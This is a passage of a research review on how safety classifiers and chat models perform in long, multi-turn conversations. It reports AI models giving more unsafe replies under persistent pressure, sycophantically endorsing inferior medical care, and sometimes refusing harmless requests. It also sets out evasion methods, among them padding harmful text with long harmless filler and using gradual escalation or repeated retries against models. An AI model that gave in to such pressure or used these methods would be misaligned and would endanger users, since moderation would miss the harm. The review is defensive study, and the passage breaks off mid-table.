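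*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) measured dilution by hiding short passages in long harmless texts. The passages came from 17 public safety datasets and were already labelled harmful or harmless. The researchers surrounded each passage with filler from Wikipedia, on either random or related subjects, to reach one of eight lengths between about 250 and 32,000 words. They also varied the position of the passage. To keep harm out of the filler, they dropped any piece that at least one of a group of classifiers had flagged. The test has 30,400 texts, and the correct verdict for each depends only on the hidden passage.

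The table shows recall on the harmful texts for seven of the classifiers.

| Classifier | 250 words | 1,000 words | 4,000 words | 16,000 words | 32,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 83.7% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 78.6% | 68.9% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 91.9% | 89.2% | 87.0% | 74.4% | 50.3% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 88.4% | 78.5% | 63.3% | 50.2% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 87.9% | 84.6% | 80.0% | 62.8% | 33.5% |
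| Nemotron Guard V2 8B | 64.4% | 47.3% | 17.1% | 21.7% | 25.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1% | 37.7% | 25.9% | 15.7% | 14.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4% | 76.3% | 13.7% | 2.3% | 0.1% |

The full comparison covers 15 classifiers, counting the strict and loose modes of two Qwen3Guard models separately. As text length increased from 250 to 32,000 words, recall fell by an average of 50 percentage points. The share of harmless texts they correctly passed fell by only 1.3 points on average, so the typical error in a long text is to miss harm.

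The fall was not steady for three of the 15 classifiers, although Chen and colleagues describe it as steady for all of them. Nemotron Guard V2 performed worst at 4,000 words and then partly recovered, while Nemotron Guard V3 and Llama Guard 4 improved slightly between 16,000 and 32,000 words. Invalid outputs also account for some of the missed harm. At 32,000 words, nearly 40% of WildGuard's outputs were not valid verdicts, and the team counted those as errors.

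The classifier gpt-oss-safeguard 20B lost the least recall, about 15 points. It was stable but not especially accurate, wrongly flagging about 20% of the harmless texts at every length. Writing out its reasoning probably isn't enough to explain this stability, because two other reasoning classifiers, GuardReasoner and Nemotron Reasoning, lost 44 and 63 points. The same model did badly on the MindGuard test, where most of the text was relevant and the hard part was telling distress from crisis. An operator can't infer from one of these tests how a classifier will do on the other.

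To test whether length alone weakens a classifier, the team filled whole texts with copies of a single harmful passage. Recall fell from 85.4% at 250 words to 67.5% at 32,000. With ordinary filler instead, it fell from 76.0% to 25.1%. Length alone therefore seems to account for about 18 points of the drop with ordinary filler, and dilution for most of the rest. The test may understate the effect of length, though, because hundreds of copies give a classifier hundreds of chances to detect the harm.

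### Where the attention goes

The cause appears to lie in attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the different parts of its input. When the model is about to produce its verdict, it divides a fixed total of attention over everything it has read. Suppose a harmful passage has n words, the filler has m words, and each harmful word gets r times as much attention as a word of filler. Ignoring the classifier's instructions, which also take some attention, the share that goes to the passage is

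A = rn/(rn + m)

If n is 60 and r is 50, an invented value, the share is 94% in a 250-word text but only 27% in an 8,000-word text.

In the six classifiers examined in detail, attention to the harmful passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level as the text grew from 250 to 32,000 words. The passage's share of the words fell by a factor of 128, so the classifiers were still largely picking it out. But their scores for "unsafe" relative to "safe" fell along with attention, and in many cases "safe" scored higher. When the text consisted only of copies of the harmful passage, neither attention nor the relative score for "unsafe" fell.

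Since these changes could coincide without one causing the other, the team also tested for a causal link. In texts of 8,000 to 32,000 words, they hid everything except the harmful passage and the classifier's instructions, and recall rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they showed the classifiers an equal amount of random filler instead of the passage, the classifiers still flagged 24.0% of the texts, so some of the original 47.8% were probably flagged by chance.

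Much of the attention to harmful passages comes from a small number of the model's attention heads, the parallel units that each compute their own attention. Multiplying the attention to the passage by eight in the most selective 5% of heads raised recall by 6.4 points. This supports the explanation, but hiding the filler raised recall by 22 points, so those heads can account for only part of the filler's effect.

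When the text was a user prompt, the classifiers found harm at the start or end more easily than harm in the middle, with a difference of about 31 points at 16,000 words. The message to be judged normally comes last in a conversation, so dilution probably affects it less than the averages suggest. But when the text was a reply, harm at the end was no easier to find than harm in the middle.

### Conversation as filler

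The team repeated the test with real chats from WildChat, which resemble the history of a conversation more closely than Wikipedia articles do. Average recall across six classifiers fell from 68.7% at 250 words to 44.0% at 2,000 and 27.3% at 32,000. This 41-point fall was larger than with computer code (35 points) or Chinese Wikipedia articles (33). Each average is based on only about 50 harmful passages per length, so the differences between kinds of filler may be partly due to chance.

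The figure for 2,000 words is the most worrying for a chatbot operator, because an ordinary long session can reach that length. But it may overstate the problem, because the test appears to present the chats and the harmful passage as one long prompt without marking the latest message. Qwen3Guard's template, by contrast, separates the turns and includes an instruction to judge only the last one.

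Training on full conversations may also help. In Kim's experiment, the Nemotron classifier trained this way had 99.0% recall on jailbreaks about 3,000 tokens long. But those attacks run through much of the conversation, so they are less diluted than a single harmful message in an otherwise harmless chat.

### Reading in pieces

If a harmful passage is too small a part of a long text for a classifier to detect, splitting the text can help. Chen and colleagues first ran the classifier on the whole text. If it found nothing, they usually split the text into pieces of 64 to 512 words, ran the classifier on each, and flagged the text if the classifier flagged any piece. They chose the piece size for each text length in advance.

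For six classifiers, this raised the average F1 from 64.9 to 82.0 but also raised the false positive rate from 16.9% to 29.4%. The classifiers had to process about 1.4 times as many tokens for the shortest texts and 2.9 times as many for the longest. Averaged over five tests, the two Nemotron classifiers' scores rose by about 40 points, while Qwen3Guard's score in strict mode rose by less than 2.

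False flags accumulate as they do over a long conversation, because each piece is another chance for an error. With 64-word pieces, a text of 32,000 words has 512 pieces, and the classifiers wrongly flagged 75% of harmless texts that long. With 512-word pieces, they wrongly flagged 35%. The rate could be higher in real conversations, because nobody removes the harmless passages that tend to trigger classifiers.

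The team also tried increasing the contrast in the selective attention heads, so that they concentrate on whatever already stands out. This raised F1 by less, to 76.4, with a false positive rate of 21.9%. The method requires access to the model's internals, so an operator can't use it on a commercial moderation service.

A classifier that reads a conversation in pieces can also lose context from earlier turns. If "She's on warfarin" falls in one piece and "How many before she'd notice?" in another, the classifier may find both harmless. The LongGuard tests can't measure this loss, because each hidden passage is labeled on its own and the filler never changes its meaning. They measure how well a classifier finds harm contained in a single passage, and reading in pieces works best for that kind of harm.

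An operator could instead put a short record of earlier facts next to the current message, much as the voice assistants did with slots. A note that the customer's mother takes warfarin adds only a few words, so it causes almost no dilution. Choosing the facts is the hard part, because the program that writes the note has to select warfarin at turn 2, before it becomes relevant at turn 4.

### Dilution and the domain-specific classifier

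Dilution matters for the proposal to send later turns to a domain-specific classifier, because those turns have the most history. The domain-specific classifier would receive all the longest inputs, while the general-purpose classifier would receive only the openings. Chen and colleagues did not test any domain-specific classifiers, so it is unknown how well such classifiers resist dilution, unless newer work has measured it.

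Specialized classifiers may be able to catch a dangerous message that follows a harmless history. MindGuard's training dialogues included such cases, and it did well on fairly long test conversations. A classifier specialized in medicines might give more weight to a drug name than a general one would, which would mean a larger r in the formula above.

However, MindGuard is a further-trained Qwen3Guard, and Qwen3Guard 8B in strict mode lost 54 points of recall as the text grew from 250 to 32,000 words. Chen and colleagues compared six general classifiers with the models they were built from and found that safety training had mostly strengthened attention heads that were already selective, rather than creating new ones. Further training on a domain may work the same way and leave the specialised classifier with much the same weakness. MindGuard's training sequences also stopped at 4,096 tokens,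 or about 3,000 words, so its behaviour on longer sessions is hard to predict.

It takes fairly little effort for an operator to test how earlier conversation affects the two classifiers. It can add messages that experts have labelled as harmful to the end of its own harmless conversations, at several lengths, and compare the classifiers' recall. The test should also include some conversations that end with harmless messages, because a long history can cause false flags.

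### When an old flag sticks

The opposite of dilution is a stale flag, where something earlier in the conversation makes a later, harmless message look harmful. Drupal's option to check every user message creates stale flags by design, because it stops the request if the service flags any user message in the history. Suppose a customer makes a threat at turn 3, then apologises and asks about opening hours at turn 4. If the website keeps the threat in the history, the option will stop that question and every message after it.

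The same happens after a false flag. Suppose again that a classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages, with independent errors, and gives the same verdict each time it rereads a message. Each false flag would also stop every later message, so the component would stop an average of 16% of the messages in a harmless conversation with 17 user messages. If it checked only the latest message each time, it would stop an average of 2%.

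A classifier that reads the history as context can make a subtler version of this mistake by flagging an acceptable reply because the conversation around it is about something forbidden. Sun and colleagues' training data includes a good test of this. They took conversations in which the assistant broke a rule and replaced only its last reply with an acceptable one. For example, the user might still be asking for a forbidden discount, but the assistant no longer offers one. Given the written rules and a few examples, GPT-4 correctly passed 99.3% of ordinary harmless exchanges but only 63.6% of these. It flagged the rest, probably because of the surrounding conversation.

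Training largely corrected the problem. The team's own classifier, trained on many such pairs, passed 96.6% of the edited exchanges. It had an advantage because GPT-4 generated the test conversations by the same method as the training data. The window also covered only two turns, but the training method would work just as well with longer histories. A pharmacy could take conversations that contain a harmful message, add a harmless question a few turns later, and train the classifier to pass that question.

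Filler on a related subject had a similar effect in the LongGuard tests, making harmful passages slightly easier to detect, by 2 to 4 points on average. Chen and colleagues suggest that related text keeps the classifier sensitive to risk. That sensitivity might also lead it to flag more harmless messages, which would be a particular nuisance in a counselling service, where nearly all of the earlier conversation is about painful subjects.

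The chat models in the DailySafe test were also sometimes too cautious. Even after the edit had removed the risk, they did not tell the user to go ahead in 15% to 29% of their replies. Some of those replies asked a reasonable question first, so not all were mistakes.

An operator shouldn't ignore old flags altogether. If a user discloses a suicide plan and then asks about sleep, a counselling service should still take the disclosure into account. The simplest solution is to record a verdict on the current message and a separate risk level for the conversation, which a detector that scores the whole exchange could supply. The service can then answer the question about sleep and still offer the user a crisis line.

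## What happens to a model's safety as a conversation goes on?

Earlier turns affect the chat model as well as the classifier. Under pressure from a user, many chat models give more unsafe replies later in a conversation than at the start, so a classifier may have more to catch in later turns. The kinds of replies it has to catch depend on why the model's replies changed.

### Attack, drift or a new subject

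In a multi-turn jailbreak, someone tries to get disallowed output by spreading the request over several turns. The pharmacy conversation could be one, if the user meant from the start to harm the mother. A classifier that checks one message at a time may not flag the early messages. Its best chance of detecting the jailbreak may come only when a reply states the dangerous information outright.

A model's behaviour can also drift without an attacker. Suppose a customer keeps saying that her father hates the blood tests he needs while taking warfarin. The chatbot insists on the tests at first, but three messages later it agrees that he can skip them. An input classifier would have no reason to flag her messages. The chatbot's reply would be polite and contain no alarming words, so an output classifier would probably flag it only if its training covered the tests.

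When a user changes the subject, the model's behaviour may not change at all. If a customer asks about tablets and then about parking, the parking question reads like the start of a new conversation, so a classifier can judge it almost as well without the earlier messages.

### A user who keeps asking

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured what happens when a user pursues the same harmful goal for up to 51 replies. They tested three models with publicly available weights: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Google's Gemma 4 26B. They used two opening prompts, one asking for medical guidance that should come from a professional and the other asking about building weapons. A second copy of the model being tested played the user, and Llama Guard 4 labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

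For short conversations, Salmani and Lewis searched every path through a tree. The model wrote two replies to the opening prompt, the simulated user wrote two follow-ups to each reply, and so on. They built ten such trees for each model and prompt. Each message after the opening prompt adds one level of depth, so depth 11 is the model's sixth reply, and 2¹¹ = 2,048 paths lead to it. Because the number of paths doubles with every message, they instead sampled 2,500 single paths per model and prompt for long conversations, up to depth 101.

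The table gives the share of safe replies.

| Model | Medical, 1st reply | Medical, 6th | Medical, 51st | Weapons, 1st reply | Weapons, 6th | Weapons, 51st |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 90% | 46% | 28% | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 43% | 22% | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 85% | 38% | 15% | 100% | 52% | 36% |

In one of Llama's trees for the medical prompt, the share fell from nearly all replies at the start to about 45% at depth 11, close to the ten-tree average of 43%. Averaged over the six combinations of model and prompt, the share fell by 47 percentage points in the first six replies and by only 19 in the next 45. The figures for the first reply are the least certain because each combination has only 20 first replies, two from each of ten trees.

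All three models did worse on the medical prompt. By the sixth reply, an average of 42% of the medical replies were safe, compared with 56% of the replies about weapons. Each domain had only one prompt, so the difference may come from the particular prompts. The medical label is also debatable, since a reply that gives a correct dose might count as unsafe on the grounds that a doctor should have given it. A pharmacy's chatbot is partly meant to answer such questions, so these figures do not show how often it would endanger a customer.

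Llama Guard rated the simulated user's messages as safer as the conversation went on. After a depth of about 30 to 40, it rated around half or more of them safe for much of the conversation, while the model's replies continued to get worse. An input classifier that read each message alone would therefore have had less to flag as the replies became more dangerous.

Salmani and Lewis suggest that the model's earlier concessions stay in the history and make further ones more likely. They caution that accumulated history may not be the only cause, because a message that Llama Guard rates safe can still pursue the harmful goal indirectly, and the number of turns, the user's messages and the model's past replies all increase together. They also note that a hostile conversation may influence a judge that reads all of it, much as an earlier flag can persist. They did not check the labels against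 human reviewers' judgments.

### Older models and newer ones

The jailbreaks that Kim used to test compressed conversations come from *SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of 4,053 Chinese and English dialogues of 3 to 10 turns. The SafeDialBench team tested 19 models that are now old, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. At each turn, the model received a prewritten history and wrote only the next reply, which GPT-3.5 Turbo scored from 1 to 10.

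Cao and colleagues report turn-by-turn scores for attacks that use false arguments. The scores fluctuated over the first three turns and fell markedly after turn 4, especially on ethics and aggression. Every model received the same history, so a model's own earlier concessions cannot explain the fall. But people wrote the user's messages to steer each dialogue towards harm, so the later requests were probably more harmful. Attacks that gradually changed the topic were among the least effective.

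Cao and colleagues count an attack as successful if the score is below 7, and most of the models' average scores lie between about 6.6 and 8.3. A slightly stricter or more lenient judge could therefore change many of the verdicts, and with them the dataset's success rates.

*ADVERSA* (2026) reports little sign of a gradual decline in safety in a small test of newer models. An attacker model held five conversations each with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. It succeeded in four of the 15, three times in the first round and once in the second. The average lengths imply that the other 11 conversations ran for ten rounds without success. Fifteen conversations are too few to estimate a success rate, and the attacker refused to continue in three rounds against Gemini, which made Gemini look somewhat safer.

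An attacking model's refusals can hide a decline in the target's safety. *MultiTurnPSB* (2026) describes a medical test in which a Claude model attacked another copy of itself in 466 conversations. The attacker refused in 7.9% of them at turn 2, 32.2% at turn 3 and 53.9% at turn 4, while a GPT-4o-mini attacker never refused. The test passed each refusal to the target as an ordinary user message and scored the reply, which made the later turns look safer than they should have.

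### More turns or more attempts?

The chance of at least one unsafe reply grows with the number of turns, just as the chance of at least one false flag does, even if the risk per reply stays the same. If each reply independently has a 5% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe reply in ten turns is about 40%.

In *CompanionSafe*, the developers generated separate sets of companion chatbot conversations with one, three, five and seven turns, and counted a conversation as unsafe if any reply was unsafe. The last column of the table gives the calculated share of seven-turn conversations that would be unsafe if each reply independently had the risk measured in one-turn conversations.

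| Chat model | Unsafe conversations, 1 turn | Unsafe conversations, 7 turns | Expected from seven equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.2% | 5.4% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.5% | 8.1% | 22% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 2.6% | 18.5% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.0% | 39.0% | 59% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.0% | 57.9% | 84% |
| Average of all ten models | 9.8% | 28.1% | 44% |

Nine of the ten models did better than the calculation predicts, and MiniMax-M3 did slightly worse. The higher rate in longer conversations is therefore not evidence that each new turn is riskier than the last.

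The one-turn figure may be a poor baseline, though, because the simulated user seems to have pressed less hard at first when it had seven turns. About 4.6% of the seven-turn conversations became unsafe at the first reply, roughly half the rate in one-turn conversations. Among conversations that were still safe, the risk of becoming unsafe was about 6% per turn at turns 2 and 3, 5% at turns 4 and 5, and 3% at turns 6 and 7. Some of this later decline probably occurred because the most vulnerable conversations had already become unsafe.

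Salmani and Lewis measured the share of safe replies at each depth and continued each conversation after an unsafe reply. The share fell sharply as conversations went on. More chances to fail would have left it level if an unsafe reply had been equally likely at every turn, so something about the later turns made unsafe replies more likely.

Another way to separate turns from attempts is to give an attacker the same number of messages with and without a conversation history. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *MUSE*. They used three methods to pursue 200 harmful goals against six models, with up to ten messages per goal. One method sent a rewritten prompt each time, and the model had no record of previous attempts. The other two each continued a single conversation, one escalating gradually and the other applying strong pressure from the start.

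| Method | Full compliance | Full or partial compliance |
|---|---|---|
| One direct request | 3.1% | 4.4% |
| New prompts without history | 74.8% | 92.9% |
| Gradual escalation | 28.5% | 72.6% |
| Strong pressure | 27.5% | 36.2% |

Repeated attempts without history had the highest rate of full compliance on all six models. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, the rate was 46% of goals, compared with 13% for gradual escalation. Attackers can evidently benefit from trying again without having a long conversation.

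But the three methods also use different kinds of prompts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of history. The judge read each reply alone and could have missed harm spread over several replies, which puts the two conversational methods at a disadvantage. The results also depended heavily on the attacker model. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3 on a set of 50 goals, full compliance rose from 25% to 69% under gradual escalation and from 69% to 83% for new prompts.

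The number of attempts also affects comparisons between multi-turn attacks. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested five methods on 159 harmful goals, first with up to 50 exchanges with the model per goal, then with only ten and no restarts. The success rates of three methods fell by 12 to 36 percentage points, depending on the model, while that of the gradual escalation method changed by no more than about five points. A large part of the success of some multi-turn attacks therefore comes from restarts and retries rather than from the conversation itself.

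The choice of judge affected the measured success rate as much as the budget did. One method had a reported success rate of 71% on GPT-5, but only 12% when three judges had to agree. With the smaller budget and agreement from all three judges, the best method succeeded on 25% of the goals against GPT-5 and 67% against GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues did not include a method without history, so their figures don't measure how much a conversation adds to the success rate.

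*MultiBreak* (2026) reports a more direct comparison, in which multi-turn attacks and single adversarial prompts each got one attempt at the same harmful goals. The multi-turn attacks succeeded more often, and the gap widened with the number of turns. However, the dataset groups its conversations by the number of turns a successful jailbreak required, so they seem to have already worked against some model, while another program generated the single prompts. That selection would exaggerate the advantage of extra turns.

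### When nobody is attacking

A chat model can also become less reliable when the user has no harmful aim. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split complete instructions for tasks such as writing code into pieces and revealed them over several turns. The average score of 15 models fell from 90% to 65%, and scores dropped even in two-turn conversations. The models' best results declined a little, but the main change was a much wider gap between their best and worst attempts at the same task.

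Laban and Hayashi found that models guessed missing details too early and then relied on their own wrong answers. If a pharmacy customer asked about ibuprofen and mentioned warfarin only two messages later, a chatbot might still rely on its earlier approval of ibuprofen. But the tasks did not test safety, so the finding is evidence only about reliability.

Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (*When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, 2026) tested newer models on medical and veterinary advice. They mainly studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user even when that means giving a wrong answer. They wrote 450 cases in which someone asks about the care of an elderly parent, a child or an animal, and gave the tested model all the patient's details at the start. Another model played the caregiver for up to five turns.

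In the neutral control, the caregiver asked follow-up questions without stating a preference. In other versions, the caregiver wanted either an inferior treatment or the recommended one. The last three columns of the table show the share of cases with an inappropriate reply by turn 5, counting only those in which the model's first neutral reply was appropriate.

| Chat model | First neutral reply appropriate | Neutral follow-up | Caregiver wants inferior care | Caregiver wants recommended care |
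|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.4% | 3.9% | 33.9% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95.1% | 4.2% | 32.7% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90.9% | 15.8% | 44.4% | 16.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 19.3% | 70.2% | 20.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 88.0% | 27.5% | 37.5% | 26.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 74.4% | 40.8% | 74.9% | 38.0% |

The neutral figures may not show any decline in the models. Claude Sonnet 5's 19.3% accumulated over four follow-up replies, or about 5% per reply, which is less than the 11.3% of its first replies that were inappropriate. The other five models also had lower rates per follow-up reply than for first replies. The comparison is not entirely fair, because cases that a model answered well at first are probably easier for it. Still, having more chances to give an occasional bad answer could explain all the neutral figures.

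Repeated chances to fail cannot account for the results when the caregiver wanted inferior care. Claude Sonnet 5 had given inappropriate advice in 7.1% of cases after its first reply, 42.0% after its second and 70.2% after its fifth. If each of the five replies had an independent 7.1% chance of containing inappropriate advice, the total would reach only 31%. Every model had its largest increase at turn 2, when the caregiver first responded to the model's advice, so the exchange itself seems to matter here.

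Persistence alone did not cause the change. When the caregiver kept asking for the recommended treatment, results were close to those in the neutral control. Mishra and colleagues also gave the models identical conversation histories within each condition, so that differences in the models' earlier replies could not affect the outcome. Every model they tested still gave more inappropriate advice when the caregiver preferred inferior care.

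The size of the effect is less certain, because a model judged the advice. Two medical trainees reviewed 60 of the conversations about children and elderly parents. In their ratings of a matched subset, a preference for inferior care raised the rate of inappropriate advice by 20.0 and 16.7 percentage points, compared with 46.7 points in the model's ratings. The trainees' ratings support the direction of the effect but suggest that the table may considerably overstate its size.

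Instructions to the chat model can reduce the problem. Mishra and colleagues told models in the children's cases to put appropriate care first while acknowledging the caregiver's wishes. When the caregiver wanted inferior care and had an assigned personality, such as anxious or authoritative, the share of cases with inappropriate advice fell from 56.7% to 42.1% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 40.1% to 32.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An output check would still have to catch much of the remaining inappropriate advice.

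A general classifier may struggle to detect such advice. In one simulated conversation about a baby with a respiratory infection, Kimi K2.5 correctly advised against antivirals but also suggested tilting the cot mattress. An inclined surface can obstruct a baby's breathing, but a general list of harms would not obviously cover this suggestion. A classifier trained on infant care could recognise the danger from that reply alone. The models also gave inappropriate advice in 3.6% to 25.6% of their first replies to neutral questions.

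## Can a classifier detect an attack spread over several turns?

Some general classifiers detect multi-turn attacks almost perfectly in one test, while similar classifiers do little better than chance in another. Much of the difference comes from how researchers build the test conversations. Several teams have developed trajectory detectors for attacks like the pharmacy conversation. These detectors score how a conversation develops over several turns.

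### Taking the highest score

The simplest method needs only an ordinary classifier. It scores each message separately, and the conversation gets the highest of those scores. If sᵢ is the score of message i, the score after n messages is

S = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

and the system flags the conversation when S reaches a threshold. Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, used the highest score in this way to compare ordinary classifiers with their own trajectory detector.

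Suppose a classifier scores the first four pharmacy messages 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.45. With a threshold of 0.5, the conversation passes. A threshold of 0.4 would catch it, but would also flag every harmless conversation with even one message scoring 0.4 or higher.

The third message's score of 0.30 doesn't affect the result, although two suspicious messages in a row are more worrying than one. The order of the messages doesn't affect it either. Because S can never fall, one false alarm keeps the conversation flagged until it ends.

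### Keeping a running record of risk

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, study what they call conversational risk accumulation (CRA). By their definition, the conversation as a whole is unsafe, every turn scores below the threshold when judged alone, and a detector with access to the history could find the risk. The highest-score method therefore misses these attacks by definition. Their own detector updates three signals after each turn:

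- **Drift** measures how far the conversation has moved from its original purpose. The detector represents the text as vectors, lists of numbers that capture meaning, and computes one minus their cosine similarity.
- **Information** measures how much the chat model has revealed about each person, organisation or place. A public fact adds 0.05 to the total for that person or thing, and a highly restricted one adds 0.35.
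- **Compliance** measures whether the chat model has been refusing less often over the last few turns, six by default.

The first version of the detector rescales drift and compliance to between 0 and 1, like the information signal, and adds the three together:

risk = 0.35 × drift + 0.45 × information + 0.20 × compliance

This weighted sum works poorly. Mishra and colleagues tested it on synthetic eight-turn conversations, pairing each attack with a harmless conversation of the same length on a similar topic, and its AUROC was only 0.598. It did worst on attacks that gather facts about a private person. The harmless counterparts were about famous people such as Marie Curie and contained more names that the software recognised, so they looked riskier than the attacks. The compliance signal, a crude search for refusal keywords, agreed with Llama Guard 3 on only 11.5% of the 200 turns the team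 checked.

CRA-Net, the second version, replaces the sum with a small neural network of about 52,000 parameters. At each turn, the network takes in the three signals and five other numbers, including the turn number and the score from an ordinary classifier. It combines these with a running summary of the earlier turns to produce a new risk score.

CRA-Net's AUROC on the same test was 0.993. But when the team paraphrased the templates behind the conversations and repeated the experiment, the AUROC fell to 0.829, so the network had partly learned to recognise stock phrases. A variant trained to ignore the type of attack scored 0.919 in both experiments.

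Unfamiliar types of attack are a bigger problem. When the team trained CRA-Net on four types and tested it on the fifth, its AUROC averaged 0.628. For two of the five types it was below 0.5, so CRA-Net usually scored harmless conversations higher than attacks.

The results are also sensitive to the threshold. At a threshold of 0.476, a later version of the variant flagged every ordinary chat that the team used to measure false alarms, but at 0.492 it flagged none. The team reports that recall on the synthetic test set was 90% at the lower threshold and 100% at the higher one. Raising a threshold cannot increase recall on the same conversations, so at least one of these recall figures must be wrong.

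### Encoding the messages, then the sequence

A detector can also learn directly from the text of the whole conversation, but this takes a lot of computation. A standard language model compares every token with every other, so 24 messages of 256 tokens each require about 38 million comparisons per layer. Comparing tokens only within each message requires about 1.6 million.

*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector, built at the security company Zscaler, that uses this saving. A first model reads each message separately and produces a summary vector for the message and a vector for each token. A second, smaller model reads the summaries in order, with information about who wrote each message, and can also use the token vectors. It then estimates the probability that the conversation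 is a jailbreak. In the pharmacy conversation, the first model would process "How many before she'd notice?" without the mention of warfarin, and the second model would connect the two.

On 14,038 conversations, the detector had 95.9% precision, 92.1% recall and an F1 of 0.939. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest competitor, had an F1 about 0.07 lower and twice the false positive rate. The detector's false positive rate was 2.26 percentage points lower when it looked back at individual tokens than when it read only the summaries.

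These are the company's own results, and they apply to complete conversations without the final reply. The detector can also score a conversation after each message, which an operator would need to stop an attack in progress. It keeps only the latest 24 messages, or 12 turns, so in a long session it would lose the mention of warfarin at turn 2.

### Predicting an unsafe reply

SafeDream tries to raise the alarm before the chat model gives an unsafe reply. It works in four steps:

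1. Before each reply, it reads the chat model's internal state and compresses it into 69 numbers related to safety.
2. A small network converts these numbers into a risk score r between 0 and 1.
3. A running total G adds up the evidence from each turn.
4. If the total is high but still below the alarm level, another network predicts how the next three turns might go. It does this eight times with user messages taken from attacks and eight times with harmless ones. If the attack messages push the predicted total much higher than the harmless ones do, SafeDream raises the alarm early.

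The running total after turn t is

Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + log(rₜ/(1 − rₜ)) − κ)

where κ is the average value of the logarithm in harmless conversations. The total stays near zero while the scores are ordinary and climbs when they are repeatedly high. The table applies this formula to the four invented pharmacy scores, with κ = −2.2 and an alarm level of 3, both also invented.

| Turn | Score | Highest score so far | Running total |
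|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 3.4 |

The running total passes the alarm level at turn 4, although no single score reaches 0.5. The fourth message adds only 2.0, so there would be no alarm without the third. Five more messages with a score of 0.05 would bring the total back to zero, so earlier suspicious messages stop counting if the conversation stays harmless.

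SafeDream needs access to the chat model's internal state, which companies that rent a model through a commercial service usually don't have. Yan and colleagues tested it with only one chat model, Qwen2.5-7B, and an operator would have to retrain SafeDream for any other.

### How early is early enough?

If the pharmacy chatbot answers the fourth message with a specific number of tablets, an alarm at turn 5 comes too late to keep that number from the user. The service can still refuse further help or alert a human reviewer. The alarm also classifies the conversation correctly, so it improves the detector's AUROC as much as an alarm at turn 1 would.

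Researchers therefore also measure when the alarm comes. Time to detection usually means the number of turns before the first alarm, counted from the start of the conversation or of the attack. Lead in turns compares the alarm with the first unsafe reply:

lead = c − t

The lead is c − t, where c is the turn with the first unsafe reply and t is the turn with the first alarm. Suppose an attack starts at turn 3, the alarm comes at turn 5 and the first unsafe reply comes at turn 6. The time to detection is five turns from the start of the conversation, or two from the start of the attack, and the lead is one turn. A lead of zero can be enough if the system holds back each reply until the classifier has checked it. A negative lead means the user had already received an unsafe reply before the alarm.

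SafeDream's average lead was between 1.06 and 1.20 turns on three collections of jailbreaks. Five ordinary classifiers that judged each turn separately had average leads between −0.89 and −0.07. But these figures depend on what counts as an unsafe reply. Yan and colleagues counted a reply as unsafe if at least two of three other classifiers flagged it. When one flag was enough, SafeDream's average lead on their main collection fell from 1.11 to −1.53, meaning its alarm came about a turn and a half too late.

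Earlier alarms can also mean more false alarms. A detector that flagged every conversation at turn 1 would have the longest possible lead, but it would flag all the harmless ones too. Removing SafeDream's running total increased its lead from 1.11 to 1.49 turns but raised its false positive rate from 7.9% to 13.8%.

CRA-Net shows the same trade-off between early alarms and false alarms. On the first synthetic test, it raised its first alarm with an average of 1.83 turns left in the conversation and wrongly flagged 0.8% of harmless conversations. The variant raised its first alarm with 3.65 turns left, but wrongly flagged 29.2%. Lead can't be measured for attacks that the detector never flags, so it means little without recall, which was 88.7% for SafeDream on its main collection.

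### When length gives the answer away

A detector can score very well on a test just because the attacks are longer or shorter than the other conversations. Mishra and colleagues found an extreme case in CoSafe, a public collection of conversations. Its 750 gradual attacks all have three user messages, while the 1,050 conversations in the comparison group all have one, so counting user messages gives a perfect AUROC of 1.

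The team's weighted sum had an AUROC of 0.9999 on this collection. When they compared the same attacks with 132 harmless conversations that also had three user messages, the AUROC fell to 0.083. The weighted sum usually gave the harmless conversations higher scores than the attacks, because ordinary users changed the subject more, which increased drift.

In *PSYCHOPASS*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) ran 7,525 gradual jailbreaks against four chat models and tried to predict which would succeed. Successful attacks were shorter, because each attack stopped when it succeeded, after an average of 3.3 turns, or was counted as a failure after eight. Models that used features related to length separated successful from failed attacks with an AUROC of 0.991. A detector that had learned from CoSafe to treat long conversations as dangerous would have got almost all of these predictions wrong.

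To remove the effect of length, Ozmen and Majumdar kept only the 2,926 attacks that had lasted at least six turns and cut them all to six. They represented each message as a point based on its words and treated the conversation as a path through those points. A logistic regression model used features of the path, such as its length and the timing of sudden jumps, to predict whether the attack would succeed. The table compares the model's AUROC with that of Llama Guard 4 when both were given only the opening turns.

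| Turns available | Model of conversational shape | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|
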